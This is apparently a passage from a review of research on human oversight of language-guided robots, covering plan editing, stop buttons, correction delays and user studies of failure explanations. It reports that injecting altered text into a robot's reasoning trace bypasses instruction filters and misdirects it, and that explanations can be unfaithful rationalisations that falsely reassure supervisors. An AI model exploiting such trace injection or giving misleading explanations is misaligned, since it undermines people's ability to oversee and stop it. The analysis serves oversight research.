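The tasks differ too much to rank the systems by these gains. In all three experiments the person noticed things that the robot had missed, so the live figures measure a robot together with an attentive human. The level of the correction probably matters most for how much work the person has to do. One remark about the plan can change a whole series of movements, but it won't fix a grasp that is a centimetre off. A movement phrase can fix the grasp but may need several follow-ups.

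### Pointing, typing and steering by another model

Identical cups are hard to tell apart in words, so *Guide, Think, Act* (Ling, Lian and colleagues, 2026) lets a person mark a point, a box or a path on the camera image. The model takes the mark and the instruction as input and writes out its reasoning. A second network then moves the arm, using new camera images and the model's internal values behind that reasoning.

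| Guidance | Success with unfamiliar objects | Success with similar objects nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed instruction only | 27.8% | 37.5% |
| With a point | 40.9% | 54.2% |
| With a box | 56.9% | 43.7% |

A box helps more when the model doesn't recognise the object, and a point helps more when objects are crowded together, because a box may include part of a neighbouring object. Marking a path hardly helped, raising success from 27.8 to 30.5 percent on tasks where the arm had to avoid an obstacle or keep to a certain route. The simulator, which knows where everything is, supplied all of these marks rather than a person, so the figures show what a perfectly placed mark can do. The researchers added noise to the marks during training, which may help with marks that people place less precisely.

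A skilled operator can apparently accomplish a lot with a robot that understands many kinds of command. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026), a person who could interrupt the robot at any time and use any style of command solved nearly every task. The researchers call this person an oracle and treat the result as an upper bound.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary use. The participants, who included five people new to robots, typed corrections in their own words, and the robot updated its internal representation of the task. The researchers later combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a real robot arm, and report that the method worked despite imprecise wording. But they had told each participant what to want, for example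 that the robot should keep coffee away from electronics. People at home would first have to work out what they object to, which may well be harder than typing the correction.

Another model can also direct the robot. *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system in which one model writes a reasoning trace and then a short driving instruction, such as "accelerate and make a wide left turn". A second model drives from the instruction and the camera image and never receives the trace. The system scored 90.7 on a simulator benchmark, compared with 85.9 for the best earlier system, and its lead grew to 8 points in rare situations such as accidents and construction zones.

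A passenger could redirect this car by changing the trace before the first model writes its instruction, provided that the model then writes a different instruction. Once the model has written its instruction, changing the trace does nothing.

### Editing text that the robot doesn't follow

A person can redirect a robot by editing its stated plan only if the explanation meets the second requirement for faithfulness, which is that changing the stated reason changes the action in the way the explanation says it will. Suppose the robot's text labels the hammer as a screwdriver, but the arm heads for the hammer because hammers were common in its training. The person corrects the label, but the arm still goes to the hammer, and she has lost the time she had to stop it.

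Zawalski and colleagues warn that their model could write one plan and carry out another, although they found that the text and the movements usually agreed. As with the driving models, this agreement doesn't show that editing the text will change the movements. The rise in the success rate from 32 to 80 percent after edits is better evidence, because it would be hard to explain if the text didn't affect the movements.

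Two robots can also respond differently to the same words. Gao and colleagues describe a simulated drive in which their system and an earlier one, SimLingo, both produced the instruction to slow down and follow a blue vehicle. Their system slowed at once, but SimLingo slowed too late and hit the vehicle.

In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026), a model wrote a correction after a simulated robot arm failed, but adding it to the instruction for the next attempt helped less than simply letting the arm try again. In a manual check of 50 corrections, 44 named the cause of the failure, and all 50 were things the arm could do. The researchers also found that giving the corrections before the attempt, rather than during it, didn't explain the shortfall. So a robot may not make a feasible change even when the explanation names the right cause. Liu and colleagues' kitchen robot had an easier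 job, because a planner turned its explanations into new sequences of steps.

*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) gives two reasons why language instructions may fail. The model may not respond to language, or it may lack the skill. For example, a robot that can only pick things up and put them down can't pour from a cup. A person watching the robot may find these problems hard to tell apart, but they call for different responses. Marking the image might work if the robot doesn't respond to language, but the person has to take over if it lacks the skill.

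Models also differ in which text they follow. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier test that paired reasoning traces with instructions for a different task. One model, GraspVLA, did the task in the trace 94 percent of the time and never did the task in the instruction. Someone who corrected only the instruction would need to make sure the robot then wrote a new trace.

Anyone who sells a robot with an editable plan should therefore measure how often an edit has the stated effect. The test needs tasks in which the camera image alone doesn't determine what to do, as in Trinh and colleagues' experiment.

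### Sampling ten movements and keeping one that fits

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, tried to close the gap between text and movement while the robot is running, without retraining it. Their robot writes a plan that lists all the steps, the steps it has finished and the next one. It then goes through five stages:

1. The model produces ten candidate sequences of movements for the next step, such as picking up the soup.
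2. A simulator plays out each sequence to the point where the model would next write text.
3. GPT-4o receives the written step, an image from the start of the task and the predicted final image.
4. It answers yes or no to whether the result fulfils the step.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that gets a yes.

This targets a weakness seen on familiar tasks, where one version of the model wrote correct plans every time and most failures came from the movements. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese.

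With the check, the robot succeeded at familiar tasks 94 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the training data. On new combinations of familiar skills, it outperformed earlier methods by up to 15 percent. When the researchers changed the background and camera viewpoint, it succeeded 45 percent of the time, more than 17 points above the next best method.

The check can only choose among the movements that the model proposes. If a share p of the model's candidates would fulfil the step, and the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one of ten does is

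1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

This is 89 percent for p = 0.2 and 18 percent for p = 0.02. Sampling therefore helps a lot if the robot sometimes does the right thing, but very little if it almost never does.

The tests also favored the method. Wu and colleagues predicted outcomes by running parallel copies of the simulator in which they tested the robot, so the predictions were about as accurate as possible. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them. GPT-4o sometimes misjudged fine contact between the gripper and an object. It also saw only the predicted end of each sequence, so it could approve a movement that scraped a glass on the way.

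Wu and colleagues count a robot as faithful if its actions bring about what its plan describes. This check is useful, but it doesn't show that the plan gives the true reason for an action, because their plans list steps without giving reasons. If the robot picks up the soup before the butter, the check can confirm that the movement matches the written step, but it can't show why the soup came first.

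The check itself gives the text some influence over what the robot does. If some of the ten candidates reach for the soup and others for the butter, changing the written step from soup to butter will change which candidate the robot carries out. If all ten reach for the soup, the robot's behaviour doesn't show whether the text steered the model or the model would have produced the same candidates anyway.

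This suggests that a person could edit the plan, and the check would reject any movement that ignored her edit. The experiments didn't test this, since they used the model's own plans. If no candidate movement matched the edited plan, the robot could stop and report that it can't do what she asked, which would at least save her from repeating the correction.

### What a stop button has to do

A person can press a stop button without hearing an explanation or having a better plan. The button should bypass the language model, the speech recogniser and the network that computes the movements, because any of these may have gone wrong.

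| | Stop button | Correction in words |
|---|---|---|
| What the person must know | That the robot should not continue | What it should do instead |
| What must work | The button and the brakes | Speech or typing, the language model, and the link from text to movement |
| What a failure looks like | The robot keeps moving | The plan on the screen may change while the robot carries on as before |
| What happens to the task | It waits | It continues |

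Saying "stop" in Shi and colleagues' system is a convenient way to begin a correction, but it can't replace the button. The command won't work if the kitchen is too noisy for the microphone to pick up the word, or if the program that recognises it has crashed.

Controls that blend the person's input with the model's are even less suitable for stopping a robot. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, Chan and Kao (2026) insert a user's simple inputs into the codes from which the model builds its movements. The inputs guide the model without overriding it, so the arm keeps its smooth, practised motion. This could be very useful for somebody with limited control of their hands, but a person who needs the arm to halt needs an input that overrides the model.

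Stopping can also be dangerous. An arm that freezes while tipping a jug keeps pouring, and a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash. Designers have to decide in advance what a safe stop is for each machine, and the robot must be able to carry it out without its language system.

If a person can stop the robot, she can take her time correcting its plan. In experiments by Zawalski and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, the operator interrupted the robot before correcting it, so a slow correction mainly caused delay.

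### Corrections that arrive late

If the robot does not stop, delays add up as the person notices the problem and speaks, and as the system turns her words into new text and that text into movement. Zawalski and colleagues' model produces about 350 tokens (pieces of text or movement code) per step, compared with 7 for the same kind of model without reasoning. Keeping the higher-level parts of the text fixed for five steps made the model 24 percent faster, and updating them in a separate process made it 40 percent faster. Neither change reduced success in a small test.

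Such shortcuts can delay a correction in another way. In Ling and colleagues' system, the fast network uses the latest finished reasoning, so the arm keeps following the old reasoning until the slow model has processed the new mark. Many robots also carry out several movements from one batch before they use a new camera image, so a correction that arrives just after a batch has started must wait for the next one.

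Gao and colleagues' driving system took 2.51 seconds to respond on a single graphics processor. The delay did no harm in simulation, but a car on a real road at 50 km/h would travel about 35 metres in that time. The researchers had not yet tried to make the system faster.

How much a delay matters depends on what the robot is doing. *ReSteer* (2026) argues that a robot should accept a new instruction at any moment, and that researchers should measure its responsiveness separately for different states. An arm still reaching for one cup can easily switch to another, but an arm that has already grasped the first cup has to put it down, which it may never have been trained to do.

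Some mistakes can't be undone, so people have to correct the robot before it acts. When Shi and colleagues' robot made trail mix, people had it adjust its arm or the bag before it poured, to keep nuts off the table. People have time to make this kind of correction when the plan names the next step, whereas a phrase such as "move arm forward" describes only what the arm is doing now.

A correction can also stop working too soon. Zawalski and colleagues held the corrected text fixed for five steps, after which the model, given the same scene, could in principle label the hammer a screwdriver again. Trinh and colleagues replaced the trace every time their robot was about to write one, which is practical in an experiment but would exhaust a person doing it by hand.

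### Whose left, and how far?

"Move to the left" doesn't specify whose left or how far. *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026) reports that a robot correctly followed "Raise the left a bit higher" and "Move a little more to the left" while helping a person with assembly. The robot interpreted these directions from its own point of view. A person facing the robot might mean their own left, and would then see it move the wrong way.

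How far the arm should move is harder to specify in advance. Belkhale and colleagues' model uses the task and the scene to estimate how far to move, and its estimates are usually good on tasks like those it was trained on. On less familiar tasks, the arm may overshoot the bowl when an operator types "move arm left". Correcting it back and forth can then take longer than steering it by remote control.

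A robot's stated plan can help a person choose a better correction. If the plan places the screwdriver where the hammer is, she can give the screwdriver's real position. If the plan has the right position and the arm still misses, she can correct the movement. But if the plan is a rationalisation that didn't cause the robot's movement, she may correct a mistake the robot never made.

### When the correction is wrong

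Wrong edits to a robot's stated plan can also misdirect it. Trinh and colleagues tested this by giving their simulated robot the right instruction but swapping the names of objects in its trace. On one group of tasks, success fell from 97.3 to 76.5 percent. They watched five of these attempts at turning on a stove. The robot succeeded in three, and in the other two it acted on the object named in the altered trace, once lifting a box of cream cheese. In three other groups of tasks, where the robot depends less on language to know its goal, the same swap lowered success by only 3 to 6 points.

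The person making the edit might be mistaken, or might not be the owner. Trinh and colleagues point out that safeguards such as filtering instructions and asking for confirmation check the instruction but not the trace. Anyone who can write to the trace can therefore get around them.

Automatic correctors make mistakes too. During the assembly work, a checking model sometimes triggered a new plan even though the arm had already reached the right position. When Shi and colleagues tried using GPT-4V, a 2023 model, to instruct their robot, it instructed the robot to release the sponge while most of the sponge was still outside the bag. Newer models would probably make fewer such errors, but a robot that follows instructions without checking them would still act on the rest.

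As a safeguard, the robot could simulate the corrected plan, as Wu and colleagues' system does with its candidates, and show the person where the sponge would end up. She could then withdraw a bad correction before the robot moved. The preview would add to the delay, so it suits a robot that has already stopped.

Bad corrections matter more when the robot learns from them, because it may repeat the mistakes when nobody is watching. Belkhale and colleagues trained only on corrected episodes that ended in success, which should remove many bad corrections. Even so, their robot got worse at one of the eight tasks, putting a packet of oatmeal in a bowl. It often grasped the packet and then got stuck, repeatedly predicting "close gripper". The researchers suspect that this phrase was slightly too common in the corrections. They could see from the repeated phrase where the robot was stuck, and they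 think a follow-up correction, "move arm up", could have fixed the problem.

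## Experiments on people who must help, predict or take over from a robot

An operator can correct a robot's plan only after noticing that something is wrong and working out what. Several research groups have tested whether explanations help with this by showing people a robot and asking them to name its fault, choose a repair or predict its next decision. Most participants watched videos or looked at pictures, and none had to grab a robot's arm or press a stop button. Their answers are still better evidence than ratings of explanations, such as those in CEMA's user study, because researchers can check whether the answers are correct.

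### Finding the fault in a stopped robot

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, simulated a robot that failed each time it tried to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The carton might be out of reach or hidden behind another object, or the robot's navigation software might have failed, which people could not tell from a picture.

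The researchers recruited 80 people online and left out 10 who had diagnosed every failure correctly without help. The other 70 each diagnosed six failures without an explanation and then twelve more under one of five conditions. The table shows the explanations for a hidden object.

| What the explanation contains | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing | – |
| Failed action | The robot couldn't find the object |
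| Failed action and context | It couldn't find the object because the object is hidden |
| Failed action and history | It finished scanning, but couldn't find the object |
| All three | It finished scanning, but couldn't find the object because the object is hidden |

People who were told the context improved more at naming the cause than people who were told only the failed action or given no explanation. They also improved more at choosing a repair than people given no explanation. The group given all three pieces of information did best, and the researchers recommend this combination.

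The evidence for including history is weaker. People whose explanations included it did better than people given no explanation, but Das and colleagues report no significant gain over explanations that left it out. Each group had only 13 to 15 people, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

The task was also fairly easy for anyone who received the context. An explanation that the object is hidden already states the cause that the participant has to name, and the repair is easy to work out from there. The experiment does show that naming the failed action isn't enough, which matters because a robot's control program can always identify which action failed but often can't identify why.

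Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write the explanations, adapting the method that Ehsan's group had used for *Frogger* but including the true cause of each failure in the training data. In an office that was not in that data, the network produced exactly the right sentence 82 percent of the time, averaged over ten training runs. In a second study, with 41 people, explanations from the best version of the network helped participants name causes about as well as handwritten ones did, though the groups were again small and the study could have missed a real difference. The results also don't report separately how people responded when the network named the wrong cause, which would best test whether they notice a bad explanation.

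Later experiments changed the task. *Semantic-Based Explainable AI* (2021) used failures with more than one cause, let people select several causes, and scored them on how many they missed. A test using the delivery robot's corridor would need to do the same, because someone who names only the shut door can't get the robot through. In *Transparency Mechanisms to Improve Robot Failure Identification*, 64 people diagnosed failures of a simulated tabletop robot. They were more accurate when they could ask the robot questions than when they couldn't.

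### True explanations that suggest the wrong cause

LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, filmed a real robot that had to put a screw into a tray of gearbox parts. Each of 186 people watched three videos of the robot failing. In one, the screw bin was empty. In another, an experimenter moved the bin while the robot was looking for screws. In the third, the tray was too far away.

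The robot gave a different kind of explanation in each video a person watched. It said only that it could not complete its task, named the action that had failed, or named the condition that would make an action fail. The table shows how many people then chose the right cause from a list.

| Failure | No reason given | Failed action named | Condition named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
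| Bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Tray out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

Naming the failed action helped much less than naming the condition, and it didn't help at all when the bin had moved. It also misled people when the bin was empty. The robot explained that it could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one. This was true, but 52 percent of the people who heard it concluded that the bin contained screws the robot had failed to see, compared with 5 percent of those who heard no reason. Someone who makes this mistake will check the camera or the lighting instead of refilling the bin.

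The delivery robot's answer that its headcount check didn't succeed has the same weakness.

Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, measured people's confidence as well as their answers. Participants watched videos of a simulated inspection robot failing its missions, diagnosed each failure, read the robot's explanation and diagnosed the failure again. The researchers adapted their explanation types from Das and colleagues and analysed 238 sets of responses.

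Explanations that gave context, such as the robot's battery being low, made people's diagnoses more accurate. When explanations only described the robot's movements, such as that it had set off, slowed to a stop and could not continue, people became significantly more confident in their diagnoses but slightly less accurate. The drop in accuracy was small enough to be chance.

The participants had just watched the robot slow down and stop, so the text gave them little new information. It may have felt like confirmation because it matched what they had seen. An operator who gains confidence this way may stop looking for the real fault, which is worse than knowing she doesn't understand it.

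### Explaining before the failure happens

In the experiment by LeMasurier and colleagues, the explanations that named a condition also came earlier, because monitors added to the robot's behaviour tree checked assumptions, such as whether the camera image was up to date. When an assumption no longer held, the robot could explain the problem before trying an action that would probably fail, whereas without the monitors it could explain the problem only after failing.

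Of the 186 people, 127 preferred these early explanations, and people also rated their timing as more appropriate. But the content and the timing changed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The timing ratings can't separate the two effects either, because they seem to depend partly on content. The robot gave its other two kinds of explanation at the same point after the failure, yet people rated the timing as more appropriate when the robot named the failed action than when it gave no reason. A cleaner experiment would use the same sentence at different times.

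If the robot reports that the tray is out of reach before it picks up a screw, a worker can move the tray and prevent the failure. A video study can't measure this benefit of early explanations. Some warnings will be false, as the cube-stacking model's sometimes were, and people would soon ignore the warnings of a robot that called them over for every false alarm.

Some participants thought a delay was reasonable so that the robot could first try to solve the problem itself. That seems right for a missing screw, but it would be a bad policy for a robot approaching a stairwell, because each further attempt leaves a person less time to stop it.

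### Ninety-two passers-by and a robot that greets people

A person supervising a robot also has to predict what it will do. In 2024, Love, Andriella and Alenyà, in *What Would I Do If...?*, tested this with a robot that stood in the entrance hall of a university building for four days and greeted people. Its program gave everybody in view a score:

score = confidence that the camera has detected the person × the person's engagement with the robot

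Each person's engagement score depended on how close they were to the robot and whether they were looking at it. The robot greeted the person with the highest score if that score was above a threshold, and otherwise gave a general greeting.

When somebody came over, a tablet showed them a picture of the robot's last decision. One group read only what the robot had decided, for example that it had tried to get Person A to talk. Another group also read a reason, such as that Person A was looking at the robot. The last group read the reason and a counterfactual, such as that the robot would have tried Person B if Person A had not been looking. The program found these reasons by searching a causal model of the robot's perception with do-operations, much as the research group's later behaviour-tree method does.

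Everybody then answered one question about what the robot would do if another person, Bob, were also there. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0.

| What people read | People | Mean score | Right answers minus wrong ones (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision | 30 | 0.06 | 2 |
| The decision and a reason | 31 | 0.23 | 7 |
| The decision, a reason and a counterfactual | 31 | 0.03 | 1 |

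In the researchers' regression, reasons significantly improved people's predictions, and adding a counterfactual significantly worsened them again. But the middle group would have lost its lead if three of its members had answered wrongly instead of correctly. The difference of 0.17 between the first two groups has a standard error of about 0.23, so a simple comparison of the means would not be significant. I would repeat the experiment with more people before deciding whether to remove counterfactuals from robots' explanations.

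Love and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the counterfactuals might have done harm because the extra sentence gave people too much to take in or a false idea of the robot's intentions. Someone who reads that the robot would otherwise have approached Person B may think that it really wanted to talk to Person B.

The counterfactual sentence also did not match the question well. It described what would have happened if Person A had behaved differently, while the question was about Bob. It would have been more useful to somebody who wanted to redirect the robot, such as a passer-by who could learn from it that she should look away if she wants the robot to greet her friend instead. Nobody in this experiment had to redirect the robot.

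### Shorter answers to contrastive questions

An explanation can also burden people by including reasons they didn't ask for. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes a way to leave these out for belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs that choose plans according to their goals and beliefs. The method removes the goals and conditions that the action shares with the foil (the alternative the person asked about) and keeps those that bear on the choice between them.

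In one example, an agent that wants coffee from a staff kitchen fetches its own staff card. The full explanation has six parts, including that the agent wants kitchen coffee, that a colleague with a coffee machine is out, and that the agent prefers the kitchen to a shop. If somebody asks why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing one, the contrastive explanation has only two of those parts, that the agent has a card and that it prefers using its own. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated programs, the contrastive explanations stayed roughly the same length once the full ones had more than about ten parts.

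Winikoff then tested the explanations on people, using written scenarios about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. The analysis covered 104 people, who received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. When they compared the two kinds, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two.

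The preference for a full explanation may have arisen because the contrastive explanation compared the robot's action with a badly chosen alternative. In one scenario, it explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. This wouldn't have helped someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at all. A robot can avoid this problem by asking the person which alternative they had in mind.

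People who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who received full ones. On a five-point scale, the median trust ratings were 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. People who received contrastive explanations reported better understanding in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.04). With six independent tests at the usual 0.05 threshold, at least one such result would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

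In two scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were less sure that the system had done the right thing than people who had read no explanation. Winikoff suggests that the explanations may have been too long or complex. But a longer explanation may give a person more reasons to disagree with a decision, so lower confidence isn't necessarily a failure. The study can't show whether people disagreed for good reasons, because it had no scenarios in which the system was meant to be wrong.

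Results were similarly mixed in an experiment on self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, which Winikoff cites. Contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding of the car compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but they made people significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

### Templates and generated wording

The robot in the screw experiment filled in fixed templates with the names of steps in its program, which produced sentences like "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw". One participant asked for better grammar, which a language model could easily provide. *Templated vs. Generative* (LeMasurier, Tagliamonte and colleagues, 2024) compared templated explanations of robot failures with ones generated by a language model. According to Love and colleagues, people found the generated explanations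 less understandable and less trustworthy.

A language model that writes its own explanation from a behaviour tree can change the content as well as the style. It may add a detail that the listener doesn't need, or a reason that isn't true. This may explain the result, which would be surprising if only the style differed, since language models write more fluently than these templates. The models of 2024 were also much weaker than today's, so the comparison gives little evidence of how people would rate a current one.

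A fair test of wording would give a template and a language model the same cause and check that both explanations state it. The experiment could then measure whether better wording helps people find the fault or only makes the explanation more pleasant to hear. The home robot of Love, Gebellí and colleagues already separates finding the cause from wording the explanation for one of its skills.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), language models wrote explanations of charts that show how other AI models reach their outputs. The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26 points, and they seemed to trust more because they felt they understood more. These people were rating charts rather than supervising robots, but Robb and colleagues found that people can feel surer about a robot's fault without diagnosing it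 any better. Trust based on a feeling of understanding may therefore be poorly justified.

### More trust in a robot that keeps failing

The screw robot never finished its job in the videos, but people's trust in it depended on how it explained the failure. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 3.66 when it gave no reason, 4.08 when it named the failed action and 4.47 when it named the condition. People also rated it as more intelligent.

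Part of this increase was probably justified. A robot that recognises an empty bin before reaching into it is more useful than one that doesn't, and a person who knows what is wrong can fix it. But people also trusted the robot that named the failed action more than the one that gave no reason, although it worked no better, since both ran the same control program and failed at the same point. In the empty-bin video, its explanation led half of them to infer the wrong cause.

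People may have trouble spotting a false explanation when they see only one. In experiments with language models instead of robots, *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that people tended to trust answers regardless of the type of explanation, but false explanations lowered trust when people ranked several answers side by side. A robot normally gives one explanation at a time, so the listener has no others to compare it with. She could instead check it against the robot's behaviour, for example by opening the door to see whether the robot then takes the short corridor.

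Spoken explanations may increase the effect, though the evidence is indirect. In *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task* (Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld, 2024), 24 people watched a robot fail in person. They preferred speech to non-verbal and visual cues because it resembles how humans communicate. A person who explains a mistake fluently usually understands it, and listeners may assume the same of a robot.

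### A few seconds to take the wheel

The people who diagnosed the kitchen robot's failures spent 20 to 40 minutes on 18 failures, or about one to two minutes each. They could take their time because the robot had already stopped, but someone who has to take over a moving car has far less time.

In a driving-simulator experiment, *Take Over!* (2013), Gold and colleagues warned distracted drivers either five or seven seconds before they had to deal with an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds decided faster but generally responded worse. Eriksson and Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), found that drivers under no time pressure varied widely, taking between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control.

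Seven seconds' warning is too short for a long explanation. The most complete explanation in the study by Robb and colleagues, about the robot with a low battery, is 45 words long. At 150 words a minute, a car would need 18 seconds to speak it, and at 50 km/h it would travel 250 metres in that time. The car would reach the obstacle before it had stated the reason.

Even a very short explanation can help. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), Koo and colleagues tested spoken messages in a simulated car that braked automatically. People drove poorly when the message gave only the action, such as "The car is braking". They drove better when it gave only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", and they preferred that message. They drove most safely when it gave both, but felt worse. These results may not fully apply to people taking over after a long automated trip, because the drivers in this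 study were responding to the car's own braking.

"Obstacle ahead" works because it tells the driver what she has to deal with. A longer explanation should come earlier in the trip. After becoming wary of the cyclist, the safety driver in the CW-Net tests could watch the road instead of the screen on the next approach.

*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) describes a robotic guide dog whose language model may use at most 50 tokens per explanation. The researchers expect people to prefer explanations based on both the obstacles and the planned path. A 50-token explanation, roughly 35 to 40 words, takes around 15 seconds to speak, so a warning about a step has to come first and be much shorter.

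### One hundred runs, ten of them unsafe

People can also intervene when they shouldn't. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, point out that operators of autonomous boats may abort a mission because a valid manoeuvre confuses them. An explanation could prevent this, for example by telling the operator that the boat is going around an obstacle.

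But the same explanation could reassure an operator who should be worried. Gavriilidis and colleagues' system learns to imitate the boat's decisions and explains the imitation. In simulation, it predicted the boat's behaviour correctly about 90 percent of the time. One of the four example explanations in their paper gives the wrong behaviour after the boat had already begun a survey. That mistake is harmless on a calm river, but an operator reading the text couldn't tell the false explanation from the three correct ones.

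An experiment has to count both the dangerous runs a supervisor fails to stop and the safe runs she stops needlessly. In an invented example, the delivery robot makes 100 runs. In 10 of them, it will hit somebody or fall down the stairs unless its supervisor stops it. The other 90 are safe, though some look odd. The table gives her results without explanations and with each of two kinds of explanation.

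| | Unsafe runs stopped | Unsafe runs missed | Safe runs stopped | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8 | 2 | 30 | 68 |
| Reassuring explanations | 5 | 5 | 9 | 86 |
| Informative explanations | 9 | 1 | 9 | 90 |

The reassuring explanations always give a sensible reason for what the robot is doing, whether or not the robot has noticed the danger. They cut needless stops from 30 to 9 and raise right decisions from 68 to 86, but they also raise missed dangers from 2 to 5. They would look like a success in a study that reported only right decisions or only needless stops.

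Whether they are a success depends on what a missed danger costs. If a needless stop costs 1 and a missed unsafe run costs c, the totals are

- without explanations: 30 + 2c
- with reassuring explanations: 9 + 5c

These are equal when c = 7, so the supervisor does better without the explanations if letting an unsafe run continue is more than seven times as bad as stopping a safe one. That is surely true here, since an unsafe run can end in a fall down the stairs and stopping a safe one causes only a short delay.

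Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, can separate a better judge from a more permissive one. It measures how well somebody tells two kinds of case apart by

d′ = z(share of unsafe runs stopped) − z(share of safe runs stopped)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Without explanations, d′ is z(0.80) − z(0.33), or about 1.27. With reassuring explanations, it is z(0.50) − z(0.10), or about 1.28. So the supervisor has become no better at recognising unsafe runs. She has only become more willing to let the robot continue. With the informative explanations, d′ doubles to about 2.56, because they give her information that differs between safe and unsafe runs.

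The number of right decisions barely shows this difference. A supervisor who never stopped the robot would make 90 right decisions, as many as a supervisor given informative explanations, but would miss all ten dangers. Trust ratings would hide the difference too, since people would probably trust the robot more with either kind of explanation.

None of the experiments above measured takeovers or stops in this way. To do so, researchers would have to include unsafe runs and some runs in which the robot's explanation is wrong. They would also need many runs, because with only ten unsafe runs in each condition, a rise from two misses to five could easily be chance.

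### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The EU AI Act makes a similar demand of companies. Article 14 requires them to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate for the system, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
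- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 doesn't apply to robots that don't count as high-risk, and it doesn't apply directly to most road vehicles, which fall under separate approval rules. The Act as adopted in 2024 set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for high-risk systems in listed areas of use and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so companies that build robots need to check which dates are in force.

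The experiments on failed robots partly test whether people can interpret a robot's output, because participants had to infer a cause from an explanation. Robb and colleagues' confidence measure comes closest to testing for automation bias, because it can show when an explanation makes people more confident but not more accurate. But the robots in these studies had already stopped or were about to fail at a harmless task. A company could cite the results as evidence that people can find out why its robot stopped, but not as evidence that they would stop it before it hurt somebody.
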